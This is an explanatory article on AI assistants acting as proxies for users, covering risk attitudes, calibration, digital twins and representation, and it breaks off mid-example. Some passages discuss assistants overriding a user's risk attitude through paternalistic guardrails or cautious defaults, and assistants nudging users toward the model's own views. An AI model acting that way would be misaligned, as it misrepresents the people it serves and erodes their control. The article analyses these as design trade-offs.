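# AI assistants as proxies for their users: what must link the two, how to build the link and how to test it

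## What it means for an assistant to stand in for its user

A proxy assistant is an AI assistant that represents one user, so that other people take what it writes, bids or chooses as coming from that person. The idea borrows from human arrangements, such as a lawyer negotiating for a client or a secretary answering letters in an employer's name. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made proxy assistants practical. The practical difficulty is that an assistant may know what its user likes and still make choices the user would never make.

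*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates this with two people choosing a restaurant. Nate and Kate each value a dinner at Restaurant A, a fashionable new place that takes no reservations, more than twice as much as a dinner at Restaurant B, a mediocre place that does take them. Both put the chance of getting a table at A at about 50 per cent and regard a table at B as certain. Nate tries A, while Kate chooses B. An assistant given only their valuations of the two dinners and their estimates of the odds would have no reason to treat them differently.

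What separates them is their risk attitude: how much weight a person gives to bad outcomes against good ones when the outcome is uncertain. The standard theory of rational choice leaves no room for it. The theory ranks each option X by its expected utility, which is the value of X in each possible state of the world S, multiplied by the probability of that state and added up:

EU(X) = Σ u(X, S) · p(S)

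Suppose a meal at B is worth 10 units to each of them, a meal at A is worth 22, and an evening without a table is worth 0. A then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 22 = 11 and B has 10, so under the theory both people should choose A. Kate chooses B, giving up one unit on average to avoid the risk of no dinner.

One can object that Kate simply values reliability, so B is worth more to her than to Nate and they never had the same values. Clatterbuck and colleagues allow that risk attitudes can be included in the utilities this way, but they keep them separate because each is then easier to examine. The distinction matters little to someone building an assistant, since either way the assistant needs a fact about Kate that her ranking of restaurants does not contain.

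Attitudes to risk matter more as the spread of outcomes widens. A coin toss for a gain of 10 or a loss of 1 has an expected utility of 4.5, and so does one for a gain of 1,000,010 or a loss of 1,000,001, yet few people would treat the two alike. People also differ in how cautious they are. In lottery experiments by the economists Holt and Laury (2002), which Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, 56 to 81 per cent of participants were risk averse, 13 to 29 per cent were neutral and 6 to 15 per cent sought risk. An assistant with one fixed attitude to risk would therefore misjudge many of its users, whichever attitude its developer picked.

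### Tools and representatives

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published the Nate and Kate report in September 2024 with a grant from OpenAI. The report's main distinction is between two roles for "agentic" AI, meaning systems that take complex actions with little supervision. A tool is anything people use to bring about a desirable outcome, and it is judged by its results. A representative must also get results, but it carries the client's views and interests to other people, who treat its acts as the client's own. Attorneys and personal assistants are representatives in this sense, while doctors and travel agents are not. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that a representative has an extra duty to portray its client faithfully and act as the client would. Their example is an assistant that sends e-mails and arranges meetings, perhaps without disclosing that it is an AI. If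 it takes risks that its user would not take, they argue, it represents the user badly even if the meetings are successful.

An assistant's role depends partly on how third parties interpret its actions, so on the same day one program can be a tool when it compares flights and a representative when it writes to a colleague in the user's name.

Human proxies, however, do not share every trait of the people they represent. People often hire a lawyer because the lawyer will stay calm where they would not, and an executor carries out a will without imitating the temper of the person who wrote it. Faithfulness therefore cannot extend to every trait, and a separate argument is needed to show when an assistant should adopt the user's own attitude to risk, a policy called deference.

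Clatterbuck and colleagues base two design models on the two jobs. Under the proxy agent model, developers build the assistant to replicate its user's risk attitude, because the attitude matters to the user for its own sake. Under the off-the-shelf tool model, developers fix the attitude or hold it within narrow limits, because it matters only as a means to good results. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare the models on three requirements from Gabriel and colleagues (2024): an assistant should benefit its user, stay under the user's control and behave predictably.

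| | Proxy agent | Off-the-shelf tool |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes | Doing things in the way the user would do them | Best practice, and research on which strategies work |
| User control | Calibration of the assistant to the user | An informed choice among tools with different risk profiles |
| Predictability | The user's self-knowledge and the quality of the fit | The track record of each tool |

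Retail investment products are an example of the tool model. The broker Charles Schwab offers a conservative, a moderate and an aggressive model portfolio, with 30, 60 and 80 per cent in stocks. From 1970 to 2014 they would have returned 8.1, 9.4 and 10 per cent a year, with maximum losses of 14, 32.3 and 44.4 per cent. An investor with no training can understand these figures and choose a portfolio. Experts have also limited the range, so none of the portfolios is all stocks or all bonds.

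Investment also shows that the three requirements can conflict. Most people are risk averse, so savers who select every holding themselves will probably choose safe ones and earn much less than a mixed portfolio would have. Clatterbuck and colleagues take this as a case where more control brings worse outcomes, and a faithful proxy would reproduce the same caution. The proxy may also be hard to predict, since Kate can foresee what a good copy of herself will do only if she knows how cautious she is, whereas the buyer of a tool can look up its record. Some designs fall between the two, such as an assistant that follows its user's attitude to risk unless that attitude is reckless.

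Companies and researchers have begun to use assistants as their users' representatives. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Claude models interviewed 69 of the company's employees and then bought, sold and bargained over belongings for them, with no human sign-off on any deal. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents take part in group deliberations for users who are away. Commercial products keep the user more involved. In *Avatar Intelligence*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that Meta's Muse pursues a user's goals through connected applications but asks permission before it sends a message or buys something. They would like such agents to become lasting digital representatives that embody the user's preferences and values.

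"Proxy" also has a weaker sense that requires only permission. *Delegation Rights*, a 2026 paper on property and AI agents, uses "account-level proxies" for agents that operate inside a user's private accounts with authority that comes entirely from the user. This permission doesn't imply that the agent resembles the user, so an agent with every right to act in Kate's account may still send her to Nate's restaurant.

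### Calibration, and the link it is supposed to create

Clatterbuck and colleagues write that faithfulness "might require a process of calibration of the AI to the user". The calibration would be meant to ensure the kind of causal relationship between the user's properties and the AI's that lets us "reasonably take the latter to represent the former". They don't spell out which properties count, or how closely the assistant's have to depend on the user's. But a causal relationship requires more than a match. An assistant that books the safe restaurant for everybody makes the right choice for Kate, even though nothing about Kate made it cautious.

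Not all definitions require a causal link between the user and the assistant's behaviour. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) treats digital representation as the simulation of a person's behaviour so that a group's decision procedure yields an equivalent outcome. An assistant that matched its user by luck would meet that standard whenever the match occurred, but it would not meet the standard in the Rethink Priorities report, which requires a causal link.

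*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* offers a procedure. The developer elicits the user's behaviour or judgements in uncertain choices, fits a model of the attitude behind them, and uses the model to design actions that the user will approve of. The report expresses some doubt about its own proxy model, because the best evidence about a person's risk attitude is coarse. Its online summary suggests that sorting users into ready-made risk classes may work better than learning each user's attitude from data.

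Calibration to the user means fitting an assistant's dispositions to those of one user, so that the assistant's depend on the user's. Researchers also use "calibration" for two other things. Confidence calibration is agreement between how sure an assistant says it is and how often it is right. If an assistant is well calibrated in this sense, about 80 per cent of the bookings it calls 80 per cent likely to please will do so. In surveys simulated with language models, calibration means correcting the simulated answers statistically so that their totals or averages agree with those of real respondents.

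These come apart completely. Imagine a town of fifty Nates and fifty Kates. An assistant that knows nothing about any of them can announce, for each person, a 50 per cent chance that he or she would pick Restaurant A. Its confidence calibration is perfect and its fit to any individual is nil. Now imagine an assistant that sends every Nate to B and every Kate to A. Fifty people go to each restaurant, exactly as they would have gone by themselves, so a statistical correction of the totals would find nothing to correct, and every booking is wrong. (Wu and colleagues write of "calibrated trust" too, which is a property of the people who rely on an assistant and not of the assistant.)

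### Standing for one person or mirroring a population

The word "representative" has a similar ambiguity and a longer history. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the political sense of standing for others to the seventeenth century. Statisticians later applied the word to samples. In the 1890s Anders Kiaer argued before the International Statistical Institute that a partial survey could yield an "approximate miniature" of a population, including its variation and extremes as well as its averages. Critics called the idea dangerous. A representative sample in Kiaer's sense resembles the whole population, but its members don't speak for anyone else.

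The assistant that swaps the Nates and the Kates is representative of the town in the sense that it resembles the town as a whole, but it fails as a representative of each person who lives there. Designers can confuse the two senses without noticing. Clatterbuck and colleagues list several options for developers, including an AI calibrated to the risk attitudes common in the user's demographic group. Such an AI may describe the group well, but it will misrepresent every user who differs from it.

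The causal claim has a parallel in the history of statistics. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample, because he saw difficulties in defining a representative sample but thought he could define a representative method. Chasalow and Levy point out that this sidesteps the uncertainty about any one sample, because the assurance now comes from how the sample was produced. Similarly, nobody can check a proxy assistant on every choice it will ever make, so trust in the unchecked choices has to rest on how it acquired its dispositions. The comparison is limited, because random sampling comes with mathematics for estimating its likely error and the three-step procedure for calibration does not.

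Much of the evidence about fit to individuals comes from work on digital twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a digital twin as a language model that receives one real person's data and must answer new questions as that person would. It adds that every twin is a lossy representation, because no set of inputs captures a whole person. Low and colleagues also use the term for models conditioned on data from a population, which again blurs the difference between representing a person and representing a group. The narrower sense is the relevant one for proxies. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) sets a standard that fits it: a twin's answers should reflect the target individual rather than general expectations about how people score, and a low average error does not show that they do.

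A twin is not yet a proxy assistant, because its answers usually don't commit anyone to anything and the person behind it often cannot see or correct them, a complaint Low and colleagues make about such simulations. But the same agent can serve both purposes. In the interviews behind *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a researcher asked participants to let their agents answer survey questions, for comparison with the participants' own answers, and then trade surplus solar power in a simulated local energy system.

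Twins and proxies both depend on a user profile, which is everything the assistant receives about the user, including any instructions, interviews, survey answers or records of past choices. A profile may contain little information, as in Project Deal, where the interviews lasted less than ten minutes. One agent there bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. Anthropic found it uncanny how well the agent had guessed his taste, but he probably wouldn't have bought a second one himself.

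Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, separate the historical data that exist before a task begins from the interaction data that arise during it, such as corrections and ratings. They write the behaviour of a personalised agent as a policy,

π(a | s, h, p<sub>u</sub>),

which selects an action a in the light of the state of the environment s, the agent's internal state h and a representation p<sub>u</sub> of the preferences of user u. Without any information about the user, what remains is the model default, the thing that the underlying model would say or do for anybody. With Nate's profile or Kate's in that position, the same request for a table ought to lead to different restaurants. The notation allows for that difference and does not guarantee it: a model can receive Kate's profile, summarise it accurately, and still book the table that it would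 have booked for anyone.

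## What kind of dependence on the user a proxy needs

One way to make an assistant's dependence on its user precise is to write its answer as a function of three things:

A = f(U, M, C)

U is the user's attitude on the matter in question, such as Kate's reluctance to risk an evening without dinner. M is the model default. C is the context, which is everything else that reaches the assistant, including the wording of the request, the price of the meal, the odds of getting a table and the date. The user profile does not appear in the formula because it is only the route from U to A. An assistant can follow a profile exactly and still fail the user if the profile is out of date or was wrong from the start.

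Clatterbuck and colleagues ask for a causal relationship between user and assistant but don't specify its form. Four conditions on f would make this requirement specific. They come from an analysis of what speaking for someone involves, not from the literature, and a reader could accept some of them and reject the rest.

1. If U changes, A changes with it.
2. If M changes, or an irrelevant part of C, A stays nearly the same.
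3. U reaches A through evidence about this user, and not only through facts about groups she belongs to.
4. The influence runs from the user to the assistant, not from the assistant to the user.

### Following the user and ignoring the rest

A must change with U. A record of past agreement can't establish this, because it doesn't show what A would have been if the user were different. The test is to hold the model and the context fixed and vary only the user.

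A change in U should change A when, and only when, it would change the user's own choice, and in the same direction. In the earlier figures, trying for Restaurant A was worth one unit more on average than the certain table at B. Suppose Kate wants at least two extra units before she will take the risk, so she picks B. If her minimum rose to three, she would still pick B, and so should her assistant. If it fell to half a unit, the assistant should try for Restaurant A, as she would.

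This dependence is harder to maintain as the user changes over time. *PersonaTwin* (2025) describes a method for building digital twins from several layers of personal data, and acknowledges that the initial twin cannot reflect later changes in the user. The method therefore adds a step that revises the current twin using a question and a response. The response can come from real user data or from a simulation. A simulated response can alter the twin but adds no new information about the user, so A may change while U stays the same.

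A toy model shows why the influence of the model default also matters. Suppose answers lie on a scale from 1 to 7 and the assistant blends the user's attitude with the default, giving the user a weight w between 0 and 1:

A = wU + (1 − w)M

If Kate is at 4 and the default is 4, the assistant answers 4 whatever w is. Now Kate moves to 6. With w = 1 the assistant answers 6, with w = 0.5 it answers 5, and with w = 0 it stays at 4. The perfect match at the beginning gave no information about w. Subtracting U from both sides gives the error:

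A − U = (1 − w)(M − U)

For any w below 1, the error grows with the distance between the user and the default. Such an assistant would seem faithful to people with ordinary views, but those with unusual views would find that it shifted their views towards the middle.

A real model's default may change what one of a person's views implies about the others, as well as pull every answer towards one point. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with their human originals on support for regulating prices. Conservatism went with lower support in both groups, but the association was stronger among the twins. The researchers think the models probably relied on dominant associations in their training data, such as the one between conservatism and free-market values. If they are right, a conservative who favoured regulation would get a twin more orthodox than herself.

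Unstable opinions are a separate failing. *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for models that imitate particular people, found them good at surface style but consistently poor at recalling facts about the person and keeping opinions stable. If the model's opinion changes when the person's hasn't, the cause must be the model or the context. This is a problem for a proxy because a colleague who receives an email will recognise Kate's turns of phrase but can't easily tell that the opinion isn't hers.

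Nobody would want M to have no influence at all. The model's knowledge of restaurants and booking systems is the reason for using it. What should stay small is the effect of M on matters where the user has an attitude of her own. Similarly, a part of the context counts as irrelevant only if it would make no difference to the user's own answer. Kate cares about the odds of a table and presumably not about which restaurant the message lists first. (People do sometimes respond to such things, and whether a proxy should copy that too is a question about which attitudes deserve copying.)

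### Evidence about this person

Suppose an assistant knows that Kate is a 34-year-old nurse and that most nurses her age avoid risks. If it guesses that Kate avoids risks too, it may be correct. The reason for wanting more than a guess from group statistics comes from a debate about evidence in court.

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines that a weaving taxi forces Mrs Smith into a parked car. Mrs Smith knows that a cab caused the crash and that the town has only two cab companies, Red Cab and Green Cab, and she sues Red Cab. In lecture notes on the case from MIT OpenCourseWare, Red Cab owns 60 per cent of the cabs and Green Cab owns 40 per cent. Red Cab is then more likely than not to have been at fault, which is the usual standard of proof in a civil suit. Yet holding the company liable on its market share alone seems wrong to many people.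 Thomson argues that this is because the evidence has no suitable causal connection with the accident. Red Cab would have the same number of cabs whichever company's driver had been weaving, whereas a witness who saw a red cab would have seen a green one if Green Cab had been at fault.

The same test distinguishes a profile made of demographic facts from one based on an interview. If Kate were reckless, she would still be a 34-year-old nurse. But she probably would not have told an interviewer that she would rather be sure of a table, since that answer came from her caution.

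In medicine, a patient preference predictor is a statistical tool for estimating which treatment a patient would choose when the patient can no longer say. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, argues that such tools face a version of the courtroom problem. Sharadin concludes that anyone who thinks the problem is serious in law should worry about it in medicine too, and that anyone who can explain it away in law can do the same in medicine.

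Evidence about an individual user weakens, and depends more on group patterns, as the question moves away from anything the user has said or done. An assistant that has heard Kate talk about restaurants must still infer what she would think about train connections from patterns in how other people's attitudes correlate. The twins in the price-regulation study show the danger. Their originals' conservatism was a fact about those particular people, but the models still drew a stereotype from it. Group facts can reasonably serve as a starting guess, provided that what the user says can override them.

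### Who influences whom

An assistant and its user can agree because the user influenced the assistant, because the assistant influenced the user, or because something else influenced both. An assistant that talked Kate into all its own opinions would agree with her on every question. It would also pass a crude test for the first condition, since her attitudes would change along with its answers whenever the developer updated the model.

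Influence from the assistant is not always a fault. If it tells Kate that Restaurant A has added twenty seats, and she decides to risk going there, she has changed her mind for a reason she can examine, and the assistant should follow her new decision. Influence is a fault when the model default shapes the user's attitude through repetition or a suggestion she never examines, and the assistant then reports the result as her own view.

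Even when the dependence runs in the permitted direction, a user may misstate her views to her proxy. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) studies in theory how people strategically reveal their preferences to the AI that will represent them. Someone who expects a group to compromise between its members' views has a motive to tell her proxy a more extreme view than she holds. The proxy then depends on her in the right direction and through individual evidence, but that evidence is what she chose to report. She may want this from a negotiator, but it makes the proxy a poor source for anyone who wants to know what she really thinks.

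### Three assistants with the same score

Colleagues might ask Kate's assistant ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether she would travel the night before a meeting in case the morning train is late. Three different assistants could each answer eight of them as she would. The first gives the most common answer in her town, the second guesses from her age, sex and occupation, and the third has interviewed her but misunderstood her on two points.

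All three assistants correctly predict that Kate would refuse to risk a restaurant that takes no reservations. Then a friend drags her to Restaurant A, they get a table after twenty minutes, and she decides to take the chance from now on. The assistant that uses the town's average still predicts a refusal, because her change of mind doesn't alter the majority view. The assistant that uses demographics does too, because her age and job haven't changed. The interviewing assistant also predicts a refusal at first, but corrects its prediction after interviewing her again.

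| Questions answered as Kate would, out of ten | At the start | She changes one answer | After a new interview | She reverses all ten answers and gives a new interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town average | 8 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Demographic guess | 8 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Interview | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

The final column assumes that a new interview is as accurate as the old one. A complete reversal is unlikely in real life, but it shows that the assistants reached their equal starting scores in very different ways. An assistant that learns nothing can also improve its score by chance. If Kate had changed her mind on a question where the town's average was wrong about her, that assistant's score would have risen to nine.

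Comparing two users also shows the difference, even if neither changes her mind. Another 34-year-old nurse might match Kate on every demographic fact but disagree with her on four of the ten questions. The demographic assistant would give both women the same ten answers, so it would make at least one error on each of those four questions, however good its statistics are. The interviewing assistant could avoid these errors because it can give different answers for each woman.

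The interview has an advantage only while it is recent. Habermolt's agents speak from a stored memory of the user, as Low and colleagues explain, so they would miss any change of mind since the last interview. If an assistant interviewed Kate two years ago and never again, it has the right kind of evidence only about Kate as she was then.

### Indicative and responsive representation

The political philosopher Philip Pettit draws a distinction that fits these cases in *Representation, Responsive and Indicative* (2010). An indicative representative is typical of the people she stands for, so what she thinks is evidence of what they think. A citizens' assembly chosen by lot works this way. Nobody instructs the members, and their conclusions are interesting because the members resemble the public. A responsive representative acts for people by tracking what they want, so what they think is a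 reason to expect her to think the same.

Responsive and indicative representatives may agree with their constituents equally often, but for different reasons. If constituents change their minds and now disagree with their representative, they can expect a responsive one to follow them, but not an indicative one, who was only supposed to be like them.

The four conditions demand responsive representation. The assistant that gives the town's average is a fair indicator of the town but doesn't respond to anything about Kate. The demographic assistant does respond to her group, since its answers would change if nurses in their thirties all became bolder and someone refreshed its data. But it is at best indicative of Kate herself, which is why a separate condition covers individual evidence.

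In much work on digital twins, the goal is only an indicator of what a person would answer. A good indicator of Kate need not track her, though an assistant that tracks her closely will also be a good indicator.

Responsive representation does not specify what the representative should respond to. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies an old argument in political theory to AI representatives. A delegate does what the constituents would do, while a trustee uses judgement on their behalf. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that he would act as a trustee, arguing that a representative who gives up his judgement to their opinion betrays them. Both kinds of representative are responsive as long as the constituents' opinions or interests govern what they do. The choice between them determines what U stands for, but the four conditions apply either way.

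### When correlation might be enough

These requirements may seem excessive for an assistant that orders lunch. A weaker standard would require only a reliable match with the user's attitude, whatever its cause. The best argument for this standard is that the four conditions describe what happens when something changes. If the user's attitude is stable, the circumstances that would reveal a causal link never arise. Two assistants that agree with her equally often would then serve her equally well, and the one that works from averages would not need to interview her or keep a record of her private life.

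A less accurate match may still be worth accepting. Suppose an assistant orders a user's lunch on 200 days a year. She likes 80 per cent of the lunches it chooses using averages, and would like 90 per cent if it chose them using an interview with her. The interview would therefore prevent 20 disappointing lunches a year. If avoiding each one is worth 50 pence to her, she gains £10 a year, which may not justify the time and the loss of privacy.

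Defenders of the weaker standard can also point out that the law is less strict than the Red Cab case suggests. According to *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025), courts reject purely statistical evidence of liability in some settings but accept it as sufficient in others, such as toxic-substance suits. If courts can rely on statistics to decide who pays for an injury, it would be odd to forbid an assistant from relying on them to choose a sandwich.

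The evidence on digital twins partly supports this position. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) concludes that twins can approximate stable profiles and broad associations between traits, but are harder to defend when they are meant to capture change over time or a judgement that people formed under the uncertainty of a particular moment.

The argument works for lunch, and more generally for an assistant used as a tool, but it is weaker for a proxy. Somebody has to know that the user is stable, and the obvious way to find out is to ask her again from time to time, which brings back a small version of the link that the weaker standard was meant to avoid. Statistics can be the best evidence available when a patient is incapacitated and can't be interviewed, or when the victim of a chemical may have no way to trace the individual cause, but Kate is available and could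 simply answer. It is also hard to know in advance that the stakes are low when an assistant speaks to other people, since a careless yes to a colleague can commit her to a lot. And a proxy's audience takes its words as hers, which is an assumption about where the words came from as well as about their content.

### Equivalence of outcomes

Jarrett and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, give the idea that results are what count a mathematical form. They presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023 and posted the paper in 2025. Their standard of an equivalent group outcome uses these main symbols:

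| Symbol | Meaning | In their experiment |
|---|---|---|
| θ<sub>i</sub> | The preferences of participant i | Which statements she would favour |
| π<sub>i</sub> | Her behaviour: how likely she is to say each thing in each situation | What she writes about a question or a draft |
| τ | The mechanism that turns everyone's contributions into the next situation | An AI mediator that writes statements for the group |
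| ω | The final outcome | The revised group statement |
| g<sub>i</sub>(ω, θ<sub>i</sub>) | The payoff she gets from the outcome | How far she agrees with the statement |

π∗ is the true behaviour of the whole group, and π̃ is its behaviour after AI models have replaced some or all of its members. Jarrett and colleagues call it both "too strong" and "too weak" to require that π̃ be a clone of π∗, making every utterance with the same probability in every situation. The requirement is too strong because a representative need not copy features that make no difference to the mechanism, such as turns of phrase. They also consider it too weak, since discrepancies in single utterances can compound over several rounds, but this objection applies only to approximate clones because an exact clone has no discrepancies.

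They then define two looser kinds of equivalence. One compares π̃ with π∗ a step at a time, and requires that each step have the same effect on expected value under every mechanism in a chosen class. The other looks only at whole episodes and requires that the participants' expected payoffs be equal. The paper proves that every clone is equivalent step by step, and that everything equivalent step by step is also equivalent over whole episodes. When some features of what people say never affect payoffs, the whole-episode class is strictly larger than the step-by-step one, because its members can do as they like with those features. Jarrett and colleagues adopt it as the better definition of representation, and measure departures from it by

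Representativity(π∗, π̃) = max L( E<sub>π∗</sub>[Q(ω)], E<sub>π̃</sub>[Q(ω)] )

Q gives the participants' payoffs from the outcome, E is the expected value under each behaviour, and L measures the gap between the two results. The maximum is taken over the mechanisms and payoff functions under consideration, so the measure is the worst-case gap. Lower values are better, despite the measure's name, and zero is perfect.

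The experiment used data from groups of three to five people in Britain who discussed political questions, such as a tax on wealth above £10 million. Each person wrote an opinion. A mediator built on a language model with 70 billion parameters drafted a consensus statement, each person critiqued the draft, and the mediator revised it. The full data covered 1,662 such episodes, 2,290 participants and 6,872 written opinions and critiques. The team used 1,332 episodes with 1,828 participants for training and kept 330 episodes with 462 participants for validation. No person or question appeared in both parts.

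The models replaced people only at the critique stage. Each model was given the question, the draft, the person's opinion on the question, and the person's opinions and critiques on other questions. The team trained one model with 1 billion parameters and one with 30 billion to predict the real critiques, and compared them with untrained versions. Training led both models to assign the real critiques a higher probability. One participant accepted some wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The small trained model wrote that it agreed with the draft, which "captures the nuances of the issue well", while the large one repeated the participant's worry.

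The team had the mediator write its revised statement from the substituted critiques, and a separate model estimated how far each participant would agree with it. Untrained models significantly lowered the estimated agreement, while trained ones lowered it little or not at all, whether they replaced one person or the whole group. A large language model also compared the statements with those based on the real critiques. The ceiling for this comparison was the score the original statements got when compared with themselves. The smallest untrained model fell 13 per cent short of it when one person was replaced and 30 per cent short when everyone was.

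Some small models received only demographic facts about the participant, besides the draft and her opinion on the question. They predicted her critiques much worse than models that received her opinions and critiques on other topics. Adding demographics to those opinions and critiques made hardly any difference.

The experiment shows that a model can stand in for someone at one stage of a discussion when it already has that person's opinion on the subject. It does not cover a proxy that must work out the opinion itself, which Jarrett and colleagues leave to future work. They also say that human endorsement is the firmest ground for calling anything representative, and that they used a model of payoffs instead. Their stated purpose is to use simulation to help improve decision procedures, and they do not advocate substituting the models for human accountability.

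The larger problem is the definition, because a representative can pass when its input has no effect on the outcome. The gap was small when one person was replaced, which the team attribute to the mediator's tendency to disregard outlying critiques. The same problem arises in voting. In a group of five that decides by majority, one member's vote matters only if the other four split two against two. If each of those four independently votes yes with a probability of 0.9, the chance of a tie is 6 × 0.9² × 0.1², or about 5 per cent, and the chance of no tie in 20 votes is 37 per cent. If no tie occurs, a proxy that voted against its user's wishes all 20 times would still produce the same outcomes as she would have.

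Jarrett and colleagues have a partial answer, because their measure takes the worst case over a class of mechanisms. If the class includes a rule under which this member alone decides, every vote the proxy casts determines the outcome, and the bad proxy fails at once. But the guarantee covers only the mechanisms in the class, and the experiment used a single mediator. A test of a proxy should therefore include its answers on their own, before any group procedure combines them with other members' answers.

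Even if the class included every mechanism, the definition would have two gaps. It holds the user's preferences fixed, so an assistant that matches them by luck still passes. Only an experiment that changes what the assistant learns about its user can reveal this. The definition also compares expected payoffs, so it can miss differences in risk. Suppose a meal at Restaurant A is worth 20 units instead of 22, and the chance of a table is still 50 per cent. Trying A is then worth 10 units on average, the same as a certain table at B. An assistant that tries A every evening and one that always books B count as equivalent because their expected payoffs are equal, though Kate would reject the one that gambles. A payoff function that included her dislike of gambling would distinguish them, but the developer would have to know about that dislike to write the function.

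## Deciding which of the user's attitudes to copy

A developer who knows that Kate dislikes gambling still has to decide whether her assistant should avoid it too. The philosopher Johanna Thoma distinguishes three answers to this question for people who act for others, and Clatterbuck and colleagues apply them to AI assistants. On the permissive view, the decision-maker may use any reasonable attitude to risk, including their own. On the required view, the decision-maker must use the attitude set by an outside standard, whatever either person prefers. On the deferential view, the decision-maker adopts the other person's attitude as far as possible.

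Doctors and financial advisers often work under something like the permissive view. A doctor doesn't have to order every possible test for an anxious patient. An adviser cannot stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency, but may refuse to help him.

The required view can take its standard from the law, from a theory of rational choice (such as always maximising expected value) or from ethics. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that someone deciding for another person should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk until they know the person's own attitude, and then use that. Her rule therefore becomes deferential as the decision-maker gets to know the person. An assistant that started out cautious and then adjusted to Kate would be following it.

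### The adviser's lucky bet

Clatterbuck and colleagues think the choice between these views depends on why people care about risk. They imagine a fairly cautious client who discovers that her financial adviser made an extremely risky bet that could have lost all her retirement savings. The bet paid off, and she now has slightly more money than a safe investment would have given her. They ask whether she has still lost something she values.

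Suppose an assistant makes a risky bet with a cautious user's savings and wins. If she is cautious only so that she will have enough money, the bet hasn't harmed her. An assistant could then use whatever strategy gets good results, which fits the permissive and required views. If she values caution for itself, that supports deference, because the bet harmed her even though it won. She did not want anyone to take such risks with her savings.

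It is hard to tell from behaviour why a person is cautious. Pat gets to the airport three hours before a flight and Matt one hour before, though they hate waiting equally and hate missing flights equally. Pat may have a more cautious strategy, or she may value the feeling of safety for itself.

The instrumental view gives less support to overriding the user than it seems to. Someone who cares only about money still has good reason to reject, in advance, a bet that could take all of it, even if the bet would have won. Overriding the user may also be paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with her choices, without her consent, for her own good. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that this charge can apply on either view, since people may want to make their own decisions even when their attitude to risk is only a means to an end. The economists they cite say this worry is the main reason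 many in their field judge welfare by people's own attitudes to risk.

A proxy has a further reason to defer to Kate's attitude to risk, because a reckless bet in her name misrepresents her even if it wins. Her reasons for caution may also differ between parts of her life. She might not care how an assistant invests as long as her savings grow, but be upset if it risked not getting a table for her mother's birthday. A developer may therefore need to decide separately for each kind of task whether the assistant should copy the user's attitude to risk.

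### From pure deference to one fixed profile

There are many possible designs between copying the user completely and ignoring her. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven, in order of increasing control by the developer. They give reasons for several, and the other reasons in this table follow from how the designs work.

| Design | Source of the assistant's attitude to risk | Main reason to choose it |
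|---|---|---|
| Pure deference | The individual user, in every situation | It represents her most accurately |
| Deference with guardrails | The user, unless her attitude is unreasonable | It limits harm from reckless users |
| Partially calibrated default | A starting point that the user can shift to some extent | It works with little evidence about her |
| Demographic calibration | Attitudes common in the user's group | It needs no personal history |
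| Menu of fixed profiles | The user's choice among the developer's settings | Each profile can have a public track record |
| Fixed profile for each domain | The developer, according to the task and the stakes | Large investments need more care than dinner bookings |
| One fixed profile | The developer, for every user and task | It is the simplest to test |

The order is based on how much the developer controls, which is not quite the same as how little the assistant depends on the user. Demographic calibration comes before the menu, but it gives Kate no influence, whereas the menu lets her pick the cautious profile. The menu is better for a proxy, although a user who falls between two profiles has to accept a poor fit.

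Guardrails and partial calibration also differ in how they treat users. Suppose attitudes run from 1, the most cautious, to 7, the most reckless. An assistant with guardrails might copy any attitude from 2 to 6 and use the nearest end of that range for users outside it. A partially calibrated assistant might take the attitude halfway between a default of 4 and the user's, like the toy model in the previous section with w = 0.5.

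| User's attitude | With guardrails at 2 and 6 | With a default of 4, moved halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 5.5 |

The guardrails misrepresent only users with extreme attitudes, while the partial default misrepresents everyone who isn't at 4. Guardrails are therefore better for a proxy if the developer has measured the user's attitudes well. If the evidence is poor, moving only halfway has the advantage of copying only half of any error.

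Whether a guardrail is paternalistic depends on whom it protects. A driver who likes to go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit endangers other people, so a car that doesn't copy him isn't paternalistic. An assistant that refuses to put a user's entire savings into lottery tickets mainly protects the user, so it is harder to defend against the charge of paternalism. Clatterbuck and colleagues think developers may sometimes have good reason to set such guardrails, but they accept that this is controversial.

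Limits on attitudes alone can also fail. A passenger who is very cautious about being late might end up in a car that speeds, because that gives the best chance of arriving on time. The limits therefore have to cover what the assistant does as well as the attitude it copies.

Developers who must choose a default could follow Buchak and make it cautious. In her example, a driver finds that the seat belts in the back of a shared car are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but can have the belts repaired and arrive late without it, even if all the passengers would have preferred to travel without belts. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that excessive caution also does harm. A client whose financial planner is too careful loses a chance of higher returns, and treating that as a smaller harm than an actual loss already assumes an aversion to risk. The objection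 is convincing for investments, where both harms are sums of money, but less so for seat belts, because lost time is not comparable with a serious injury.

### The moral proxy problem

A developer who sets the attitude of many assistants faces a different decision from any one user. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma uses "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom an artificial agent should act for. It could act for its user, for the kind of person who would otherwise have made the decision, or for the designers, distributors or regulators who can control many such agents at once.

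A simple bet shows why the answer matters. A coin toss wins £200 or loses £100, so it is worth £50 on average:

0.5 × £200 − 0.5 × £100 = £50

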